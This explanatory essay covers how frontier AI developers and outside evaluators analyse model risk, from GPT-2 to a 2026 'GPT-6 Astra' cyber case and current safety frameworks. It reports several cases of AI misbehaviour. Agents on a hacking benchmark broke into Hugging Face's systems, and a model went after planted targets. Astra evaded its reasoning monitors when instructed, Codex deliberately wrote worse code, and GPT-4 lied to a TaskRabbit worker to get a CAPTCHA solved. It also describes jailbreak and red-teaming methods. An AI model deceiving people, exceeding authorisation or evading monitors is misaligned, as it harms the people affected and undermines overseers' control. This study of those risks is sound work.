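# AI developers' own risk analysis and the case for outside and government checks

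## What does it mean to analyse the risk of an AI model, and who can do it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Such models write prose and program code, answer questions in most fields of knowledge and, increasingly, act as agents that carry out long series of steps on a computer to reach a goal set by a user. The same abilities can do damage, since a model that can find security flaws for software developers can also find them for thieves. Risk analysis means working out what harm a model could cause, how likely and how bad that harm would be, and whether the risk that remains after precautions is acceptable. The companies that build the models do most of this work themselves and judge the results by their own standards. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much of it outsiders should do, redo or check.

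*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category as better ones appear. The paper defines the category by ability rather than by computing power or money spent, because ability is more directly connected to risk. The companies that train or substantially extend such models are called developers, or labs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, named notable frontier models from eight developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent in China. That list dates from March 2025, and the individual models on it are long out of date.

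### Six stages, with one example

Risk management is much older than AI. There are written standards for it in medical devices, and established practices in nuclear power and aviation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes a sequence of steps from the general standards: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, with monitoring alongside. Two of these terms are ambiguous. In the standards, "risk analysis" is the single step of estimating how likely and how severe a harm is, but the phrase can also refer to the whole sequence. "Risk evaluation" in the standards means deciding whether a risk is acceptable, while an "evaluation" in AI usually means a test of the model.

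A full risk analysis of a frontier model has six stages: naming the harms, testing capabilities, setting thresholds, testing safeguards, judging the remaining risk and deciding on release, and monitoring the model in use. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI had to deal with the risk that its model GPT-6 Astra might help an intruder break into computer networks.

Naming the harms takes more than putting "cyberattack" on a list. Testers need a pathway, an account of who does what with the model and how that ends in damage, or they cannot tell which abilities to measure. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes this step as risk modelling and treats it as the condition for turning any test result into an assessment of risk. For Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out two pathways. Malicious users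 might get the model to build attacks for them, or the model might cause harm with no malicious user involved, by taking actions that nobody authorised. Unauthorised action can happen before any customer has access, so the analysis had to cover OpenAI's own training and testing too. The worry was hardly theoretical: agents working through a hacking test called ExploitGym had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. (Astra was not involved.)

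Testers then use capability evaluations to measure what the model can do. AISI uses several kinds. Automated question sets are quick and broad. Agent tests give the model software tools and a task, often a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it must find something hidden in a target computer system. Domain experts test the model by hand. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools, such as a search engine. To test network attacks, AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses, and measures how far along the chain a model gets. Agent tests and ranges matter more than they used to, because many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, as OpenAI observes in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

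A low score on such a test is weak evidence of safety, because users can get more out of a model with better instructions, extra training or more tools. AISI admits that it is still far from being able to claim that it gets as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would. A score is also hard to interpret without knowing the computing budget. On a 32-step simulated attack, AISI plots each model's progress against the number of tokens (fragments of text) the model has used, up to 100 million.

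Scores can also be too high. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it on ExploitBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI then worried about contamination, where test material leaks into a model's training data and the model can recall answers instead of working them out. It therefore built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke the security of both. In the browser's case, opening one web file was enough to let the model's commands run on the host machine.

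Is that too dangerous? The answer depends on a line that somebody has drawn, preferably in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards, and developers publish their thresholds in policies known as safety frameworks. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

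- it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help; or
- it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI does not specify how many systems count as "many". But it first published its framework in December 2023, long before Astra, and the order matters because a company that sets a threshold after seeing a model's score can always set it just above that score. OpenAI also acted before it was certain. On 7 August 2026 it announced only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, so it paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules and put monitors on every use of the model as an agent. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

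A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Astra's safeguards include trained refusals, classifiers (separate programs that scan for signs of abuse) and later detection of abusive accounts. Testing safeguards often needs the opposite set-up from testing capabilities. Testers may deliberately lower a model's safeguards to learn what it can do, as OpenAI (2026) explained in a post on outside cyber tests, but they switch the safeguards on and attack them to learn whether they hold. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully, and a jailbreak is a trick that gets past its refusals. When OpenAI tested both models on its set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

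That figure means Astra failed to refuse about one request in 12. If every attempt were independent, an attacker with ten tries would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why refusals alone would be weak protection and why OpenAI has also worked on safeguards that work across conversations, where repeated attempts may be easier to notice. To test the other pathway, misbehaviour by the model itself, OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, while Astra never did.

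Because no formula turns these numbers into a decision, someone has to judge the residual risk (what is left once the safeguards are in place) and choose whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but *Path to Astra* does not quantify "sufficiently". Part of the reduction in risk came from the terms of release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get the model first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers to follow within days, while OpenAI kept the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers.

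The last stage, monitoring the model in use, has no end date. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra controls its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, better than Sol did, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI told it to. Earlier test results also become outdated, so AISI would test a model again after a significant update, when it gains a tool such as web search, or when outsiders discover a new way round its safeguards.

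### First, second and third parties

Bommasani and colleagues classify the people who analyse a model's risk by their relation to the developer. The developer's own staff are the first party, its contractors are the second, and everyone outside both groups is a third party. According to the California report, the advantages of third parties are that there are thousands of them, they come from more varied backgrounds and disciplines, and they have no commercial or contractual tie to the company. They tend to lack access, however. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, a company's statements draw on inside knowledge but carry a conflict of interest, while outsiders without that conflict often cannot see enough to assess the risk.

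Attempts to get round this blur the line between second and third parties. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "third party" assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, and it reviews and approves what they publish. The contract excerpts refer to the assessor as "Supplier". OpenAI adds that payment never depends on the findings and that some assessors decline it. Under the California definition, though, many of these assessors look like second parties. "Third-party evaluation" is now commonly used more loosely, to mean testing by any body that neither built the model nor belongs to the developer, whoever pays.

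### Doing, repeating and verifying

At any of the six stages, an outsider might do the work instead of the developer, repeat it independently, or verify the developer's account of it, regardless of who pays. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, divides assessments similarly into supplementation, robustness and confirmation.

It makes most sense for outsiders to do the analysis themselves when the developer lacks the knowledge. A software company may employ few virologists and have no access to classified information about weapons. OpenAI, for instance, invited a panel of specialists to devise biological scenarios, try them on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would answer any request, and score how much the models would help a novice.

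Repeating the work independently means testing for the same danger with one's own methods, as the security firm Irregular did for Astra. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tests against real software and hardware rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved a challenge in the top, "elite" class. These results support OpenAI's finding of a steep rise and show an upper limit to Astra's performance that a perfect score on ExploitBench could not have revealed. (Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, which suggests that the labels don't match what is difficult for a model.) The British government also ran its own test. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), testers switched off the cyber safeguards and had the models attack a simulated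 company network with no deliberately planted way in.

Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and verification, which is narrower, as confirming whether a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based check of whether a company's stated information is accurate or whether the company meets the standards that apply to it. An audit may involve both evaluation and verification. Outsiders can also review a developer's analysis without repeating it, as they did for gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download. To find out whether a malicious actor could retrain the model to a dangerous level in biology or hacking, OpenAI ran that retraining itself. Few organisations outside the big labs could run such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to examine its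 methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

The distinction matters because a verified claim may still rest on a poor test. If an auditor had checked only the claim that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the logs would have confirmed it, but the auditor would not have learned whether the model was solving the tasks or remembering them. OpenAI raised that doubt itself. Remembering the tasks would have made the model look more dangerous than it was. It is worse for safety when a test makes a dangerous model look harmless, and confirming the score would not reveal that error either.

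How much verification catches depends on its form. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors who re-run a developer's tests can find coding mistakes or scores that change greatly with small changes in wording. However, re-running a badly designed test mostly repeats its design flaws. Reviewers who study the method on paper can ask whether a capture-the-flag exercise measures real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving, but they will miss errors that appear only when the test runs. Both forms of verification also depend on the choice of standard. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI fully followed its own framework without judging whether the Critical threshold is in the right place.

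Independent repetition avoids some of these limits because the outsider chooses the test. But the Forum warns that outside methods vary in quality and that few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field. AISI, which does independent evaluations itself, thinks the science is not yet mature enough for one to certify that a system is safe.

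## How did developers analyse the risks of their own models before 2023?

Developers have studied the dangers of their language models since at least 2019, when such models struggled to keep a news story consistent. The early work dealt mostly with fake news, offensive text, bias and faulty program code. No law in the United States or Britain required a company to test a language model for dangerous abilities or to publish the results. Each company decided for itself which harms to study, which outsiders to give access and what would justify not releasing a model.

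### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues whatever text a user gives it. OpenAI had trained four versions, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and released only the smallest. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the second size in May, the third in August and the largest in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI did in those nine months. Because larger models tend to write better, OpenAI planned to learn from each size before deciding on the next.

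Four research groups got access to the larger versions before the public did. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written news, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on statistical ways to detect the model's writing.

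Of these, the Cornell work bore most directly on the release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain first had GPT-2 continue a New York Times article, picked the most readable results by hand and asked people whether the results were credible. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger versions' text credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the figure for the real article.

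In a follow-up, the researchers stopped hand-picking stories, because someone producing disinformation in bulk would not read every one. A program cleaned up 300 stories from each of the three larger versions, and 200 people per version each rated one story for believability, accuracy and clarity. On a combined scale of 1 to 10, the averages were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, from the smallest version to the largest, and the difference between the top two was not statistically significant. OpenAI had already released the 774-million-parameter version by then, so the result suggested that releasing the largest one would add little to what a propagandist could do. The test was narrow, though, because every story started from the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship.

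OpenAI also measured whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. A simple classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would give 50%. A better detector, which OpenAI built on a language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest. These tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts, which makes a detector look more useful than it would be in practice. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 machine-written articles and wrongly flag 495 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false.

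An adversary could also retrain the model. The Middlebury group trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing. The output mostly matched the ideology of the collection used, and Grover, an existing detector of machine-written text, detected much less of it than of the original model's output.

OpenAI staff watched online forums for signs of misuse. They found some discussion of it, mostly among people with little technical skill, and no clear sign that anyone was building a tool for it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that state-backed groups, which are the most likely to have both the means and the motive, are also the hardest to observe. So the absence of visible misuse was weak evidence about the most capable attackers.

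OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model anyway, citing the lack of visible misuse, the many useful applications and what it had learned from its partners. Solaiman and colleagues do not say how credible the model's text, or how unreliable the detectors, would have had to be to stop the release, and they call for better frameworks for making such decisions. OpenAI was also losing the ability to decide alone, because students at two universities had independently reproduced GPT-2 and one group had published its version.

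OpenAI's template agreement required its partners to report on their research every four weeks and to submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which it could withhold only on safety grounds. Still, the Cornell and Middlebury studies appeared under their researchers' own names as appendices to OpenAI's report, and from November anybody could download the model and repeat the tests. Few later exercises were as easy to check. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the staged release caused some debate, though other researchers continued to recommend the approach.

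### Google's documents, and the limits of an internal critic

OpenAI published its findings on GPT-2's biases, such as a strong tendency to describe criminals as men, in a model card. This is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its makers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them Google researchers, had proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Because the developer writes the card, readers learn what the developer chose to measure but can't tell what it left out.

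*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues, again mostly from Google, proposes a more ambitious process, an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. Its methods come partly from aerospace, medicine and finance. The auditors first set the scope by comparing the planned product with the company's stated principles. They then map who is involved in building it, collect documents, including model cards, and test the system. Finally, they weigh the results against the principles and produce a plan for reducing the risks. Internal auditors can see how a team made its choices, but they depend on the company they audit, which can keep their reports private.

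At the end of 2020 a dispute at Google showed how much that dependence matters. Gebru and Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with outside academics, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, about the environmental harm from large language models and the biases they absorb from their training data. Google managers asked Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names, saying it ignored relevant research. Gebru asked for an explanation and set out conditions for staying. Google then announced it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. In February 2021 Google also dismissed Mitchell, for what it called breaches of its code of conduct.

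The two sides still disagree about what happened. But by both accounts, managers intervened over a paper about the risks of a technology Google was developing, and within three months both leaders of the team were gone. The paper still came out in March 2021 because it had co-authors outside Google. A purely internal audit report would have had no outside co-authors to publish it.

### Codex and the first explicit stopping rule

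In 2021 OpenAI applied a more formal method to Codex, a code-writing model it had made by training GPT-3 further on public code. Descendants of Codex ran GitHub's Copilot, an assistant for programmers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reported that when a programmer's existing code contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could, even if the instructions asked for correct code. This gap grew with the size of the model. OpenAI treated it as a failure of alignment, because the model was able to help but didn't. Codex could also produce insecure code and racist comments, but OpenAI's tests suggested that it did not make malware materially easier to write. Codex handled long instructions badly, and each extra step in a chain of simple operations cut its success rate by a factor of two to three.

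A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described the method in detail. Hazard analysis comes from safety-critical engineering, where a team lists what could go wrong with a system and rates each item by severity and probability. Engineers usually know what an aircraft can do, but nobody knew what Codex could do, so the researchers tested its capabilities first and used the results to estimate how probable each hazard was.

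They had to extend the usual definitions of harm as well. Death and injury stayed at the top of the scale, but the team added discrimination, radicalisation and errors of judgement that follow from false information. Each hazard then got a number for severity and a letter for probability, and the combination determined what OpenAI should do:

| Probability | 1: Catastrophic | 2: Critical | 3: Major | 4: Minor |
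|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Frequent | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Acceptable after management review |
| B: Probable | Stop and fix | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Acceptable after management review |
| C: Occasional | Stop and fix | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable |
| D: Remote | Upper management decides | Upper management decides | Acceptable after management review | Acceptable |
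| E: Improbable | Acceptable after management review | Acceptable after management review | Acceptable after management review | Acceptable |

At least one developer had risk thresholds before 2023, and they included an order to stop. The outcome depended on how the team rated each risk, and the paper gives three simplified examples. The team rated the danger that Codex would help someone build a weapons or aerospace system as 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could not yet handle tasks of that size. It rated biased code and buggy code both as 2B, in the "stop" region. Safeguards such as usage policies, blocked outputs and security tools then lowered both to 2C, where upper management decides whether to accept the risk.

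That single step from B to C left the decision to executives' judgement instead of a fixed rule, and there was little evidence for it. Khlaaf and colleagues say that how far each safeguard reduces a rating is an open question, and that good numbers for the probabilities were not always available. An outsider could follow the scheme's logic and object to a rating, but could not recalculate it. The paper also lists only the most pressing hazards, for lack of space.

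### DeepMind's catalogue and automated attacks

While OpenAI was analysing one product, DeepMind, which had the same parent company as Google, tried to list the dangers of language models in general. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language;
- leaks of private or sensitive information;
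- false or misleading information;
- malicious uses, from fraud to code for cyberattacks and weapons;
- harms from chatbots that seem human; and
- effects on jobs, on the environment and on people without access.

For each risk, the paper gives an invented example of a harmful exchange and notes whether the problem had already been observed or was only anticipated.

DeepMind's researchers drew on work in AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics and race and gender studies, and on reports from civil society groups and the press. *Stochastic Parrots* was among their sources. Outside critics therefore influenced the list of risks through their published work, but DeepMind chose what to include. The paper says that responsible innovation also needs a dialogue with affected communities, but leaves most of that for the future. It also leaves the tools for measuring the risks to later research, so readers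 could criticise the list but had no test results to check.

Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately left out any risk that seemed to depend on abilities several years away. This was a reasonable way to keep a long paper manageable, but it is hard to predict which abilities are several years away. They finished in the summer of 2021. About a year later, OpenAI was recruiting experts to test GPT-4, partly to find out whether the model could copy itself to new computers and acquire money, a risk that DeepMind's cut-off would presumably have excluded.

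DeepMind also worked on finding harms faster. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Ethan Perez, Saffron Huang and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of these, along with groups of people whom the chatbot discussed in offensive terms and cases where it repeated private data from its training. A language model can generate far more questions than a team of people can, but this method finds only the kinds of harm that somebody has built a classifier to recognise.

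### Anthropic's crowd of attackers

Anthropic paid people to attack its models. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 workers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks. Each worker talked with an AI assistant and tried to get it to say something bad. At every turn the assistant gave two answers and the worker chose the more harmful one. At the end the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful).

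The workers did not know which model they were talking to. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four types of model:

- a plain language model with a single example conversation to imitate;
- a model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation;
- a model with "rejection sampling", which wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that an automatic scorer rated least harmful; and
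- a model that Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), here a way of rewarding a model for answers that score well with the same scorer.

RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, as measured by the automatic harmlessness score, while the other three types showed no trend with size. Rejection sampling gave the strongest protection overall, though often because the model was evasive. The 14 examples of good behaviour made no real difference. This was surprising because they had worked well in Anthropic's earlier tests, but those tests used a fixed set of prompts, which is evidently easier to withstand than people who adapt their attacks as they go.

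The main finding, that size helps RLHF models, calls for some caution. RLHF had trained the models to satisfy the same kind of scorer that the study used, so good scores were partly to be expected, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size, but they were not very reliable either. When reviewers re-rated a sample of the conversations, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

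Anthropic gave the workers a short list of example topics and otherwise left the choice of harms to them. The resulting attacks varied, and some were subtle attempts to obtain misinformation, but there were clear gaps. Nobody asked for malicious code, although the models had learned partly from Python programs. Some workers asked for bomb or drug recipes, and Anthropic could not tell whether they knew enough to judge the answers. About 50 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Nobody asked the model to play a malevolent character, a trick that Anthropic's staff knew worked.

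Anthropic published the attacks, so other researchers could re-analyse them and disagree with its conclusions. They could not attack the same models, because Anthropic had not released them. There was also no launch to stop, and the harder decision was whether to publish the attack conversations, which could also help someone train a more harmful model. Anthropic made that decision largely on its own. Ganguli and colleagues regret having worked "in isolation" and ask for shared standards on who should do red-teaming, what counts as a successful attack and how to release the results.

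### DALL-E 2 and Galactica

In February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in its image generator, DALL-E 2, before releasing it, according to a news article reprinted by the AI Incident Database. OpenAI chose specialists in particular fields, and they examined issues including bias, harassment, disinformation and copyright. It published the findings in a system card, which resembles a model card but also covers the filters, access rules and monitoring around a model.

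OpenAI found that safeguards can cause harm of their own. When it tried to filter out sexual images, DALL-E 2 produced fewer images of women in general. OpenAI again released the model gradually. A limited group of trusted users got access in April, and they had made more than three million images by 18 May, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI had improved its text filters in response to early use and planned to admit up to 1,000 people a week from the waiting list.

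This kind of caution works only while the developer controls the model. Before releasing its own image generator, Stable Diffusion, Stability AI similarly offered access to it through its servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* reports that the model leaked 12 days later.

Meta trained Galactica, a language model, on scientific papers and textbooks so that it could summarise research, answer questions and draft articles. On 15 November 2022, the company put a demonstration online for anyone to use. Within hours, scientists were posting confident, well-formatted nonsense that the model had written, including invented references and encyclopaedia entries on things that do not exist. Meta took the demonstration down after three days, but the model remained available for download.

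Meta had tested Galactica, and its paper on the model reported better results than other language models on standard tests of bias and toxic language. But a tool for scientists was most likely to do harm by being persuasively wrong, and the public found that out faster than Meta had through its tests. Outsiders could check a great deal because both the demonstration and the model were open, but they could do so only after the launch. Public criticism, not an agreed rule, ended the demonstration.

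### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and started recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes two main versions. "GPT-4-early" followed instructions but had few safeguards, while "GPT-4-launch" included the later safety training. Most of the alarming examples in the card come from the early version.

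OpenAI chose the risk areas and the experts. Most of the experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience. OpenAI said its way of finding them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

Testers put a set of questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy. But its answers were often vague or impractical, and longer ones contained more mistakes. OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough to build a weapon but could help people without scientific training find and understand public information. The system card does not report how many people took part or the average time saved, so the result is hard to compare with later studies.

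Another tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogues. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar compounds that were for sale. The tester ordered one and had to give a university address, but received the parcel at home. Someone could have used the same procedure starting from a dangerous substance.

The most unusual test came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent organisation METR. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without human help. It used a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included setting up a language model on a new server, running a phishing attack on a particular person and hiring people online for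 small jobs.

In one test, GPT-4 asked a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was one and falsely replied that it had a vision impairment. The worker then supplied the answer. Overall, however, ARC found the model ineffective at autonomous replication.

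ARC had access to several early versions of GPT-4 but not to the final one, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. It also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need access to the final version and the ability to fine-tune it before anyone could judge that version reliably. OpenAI released it anyway, judging that it was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. OpenAI also tested the final safeguards late. It dates its internal adversarial testing of GPT-4-launch to 10 March, four days before the release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.

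OpenAI asked whether releasing GPT-4 would make competitors hurry and cut corners on safety. It recruited forecasters with good track records, who predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce this effect. The forecasters had no say in the decision, and OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, did not wait another six. OpenAI's own process also did not fully control who used the model, since Microsoft had tried out a version in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

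The testing changed the model, because OpenAI used prompts from its red-teamers in the safety training. GPT-4 responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Users could still get round its refusals, for instance through the "system message", where a software developer gives the model its general instructions. After the launch anybody could look for such weaknesses in the product, but they could not examine GPT-4-early, the version that many of the findings were based on. OpenAI also did not disclose GPT-4's size or training data, whereas it had eventually published the GPT-2 model itself.

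### Outsiders by invitation

Between 2019 and 2022, developers involved more outsiders but gave them less independence. In 2019, OpenAI's partners were institutions that designed their own studies and published them under their own names. In 2022, they were mostly individuals who tried out a model and reported what they noticed, and OpenAI summarised the results. Involving more people and more fields was an improvement, but readers now depended on the company to select and describe the evidence. The invited experts never had the power to delay a release.

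*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that people with early access to a model may be reluctant to share unflattering results if they think the company might cut them off. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors, decide who gets early access. No such board existed by the end of 2022, and governments were not equipped to set one up. When the chair of Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) arrived in June 2023, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher.

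Companies therefore made the decisions and set the standards themselves. OpenAI's scale for Codex was the clearest stopping rule of the period, but OpenAI created it, and no outside body checked the ratings. No two developers had agreed on a level of ability that would make a model too dangerous to release. The good research of these years reached the public because some companies chose to publish it, despite what Ganguli and colleagues called strong incentives to keep such findings private. When a company published nothing about a model's dangers, outsiders could not tell whether it had found none or had never looked.

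## How do developers assess their models today?

Since 2023, the largest developers have written down in advance which model abilities would worry them and what they would do if they found them. Anthropic published the first of these safety frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The frameworks partly fill a gap left with GPT-2 and GPT-4, when OpenAI never said what test result would have stopped a release. But they are still the companies' own documents. Anthropic (2026) describes its framework as voluntary, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its framework while using it to judge a new model. Laws in California and the European Union now call for a written framework, and OpenAI keeps a separate document for that purpose, its *Frontier Governance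 Framework*, which partly overlaps with the older one.

### How a safety framework works

A framework begins with a short list of dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up the research that produces better models). Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. Roughly, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, while a Critical one opens new routes. In biology, for example, a High model could help a novice make a known pathogen, and a Critical model could help an expert make a new one.

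A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development, when incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face can happen. OpenAI later tested whether the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, and believes they would have. If so, the weak point was OpenAI's own testing environment.

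For the risk matrix that OpenAI used for Codex, Khlaaf and colleagues had to estimate how probable each harm was, often without good numbers. A capability threshold instead depends only on what the model can do, which testers can at least roughly measure. But somebody still has to make the harder estimate of how probable harm is when deciding whether the safeguards are good enough.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's safety leaders, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. All of these people work for OpenAI or sit on its board.

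Anthropic's framework used to work in much the same way. It had a ladder of "AI Safety Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories, and a model that crossed a threshold needed the protections of the next level up. The newer Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, leaves notes on those levels to an appendix. The main text starts with recommendations for the whole industry and then turns to two documents that Anthropic itself must produce: a roadmap of its planned safety work, and regular risk reports. (Critics say that this redesign also weakened earlier promises.)

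Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each, so that developers get a warning from testing before a model reaches the dangerous level. Its third version, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation, where someone uses a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
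|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3, September 2025 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by the model; automated research | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; models that escape control |
| What a dangerous result leads to | A published argument about the remaining risk | Safeguards before release (High) or already during development (Critical) | A review of the safety argument before release, and in some cases before large-scale internal use |
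| Who decides | Chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal governance bodies |
| Outside evaluators | Must review risk reports in certain circumstances | Test if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | May test if the company needs their expertise |

The last row is the weakest part of all three frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide whether the condition for bringing in outsiders has been met, so either could conclude that it needs none without breaking its framework. Anthropic has gone somewhat further. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 of its framework, from April 2026, lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust ask for an outside review of a risk report and requires the trust to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This takes part of the decision away from the executives, but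 the trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, is still part of Anthropic's own governance.

Developers use outsiders more than their frameworks require. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI brought in Irregular, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and four private red-teaming organisations. The frameworks' conditional wording matters most when a company is in a hurry, because it could then skip outside assessment without breaking a promise.

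### System cards and risk reports

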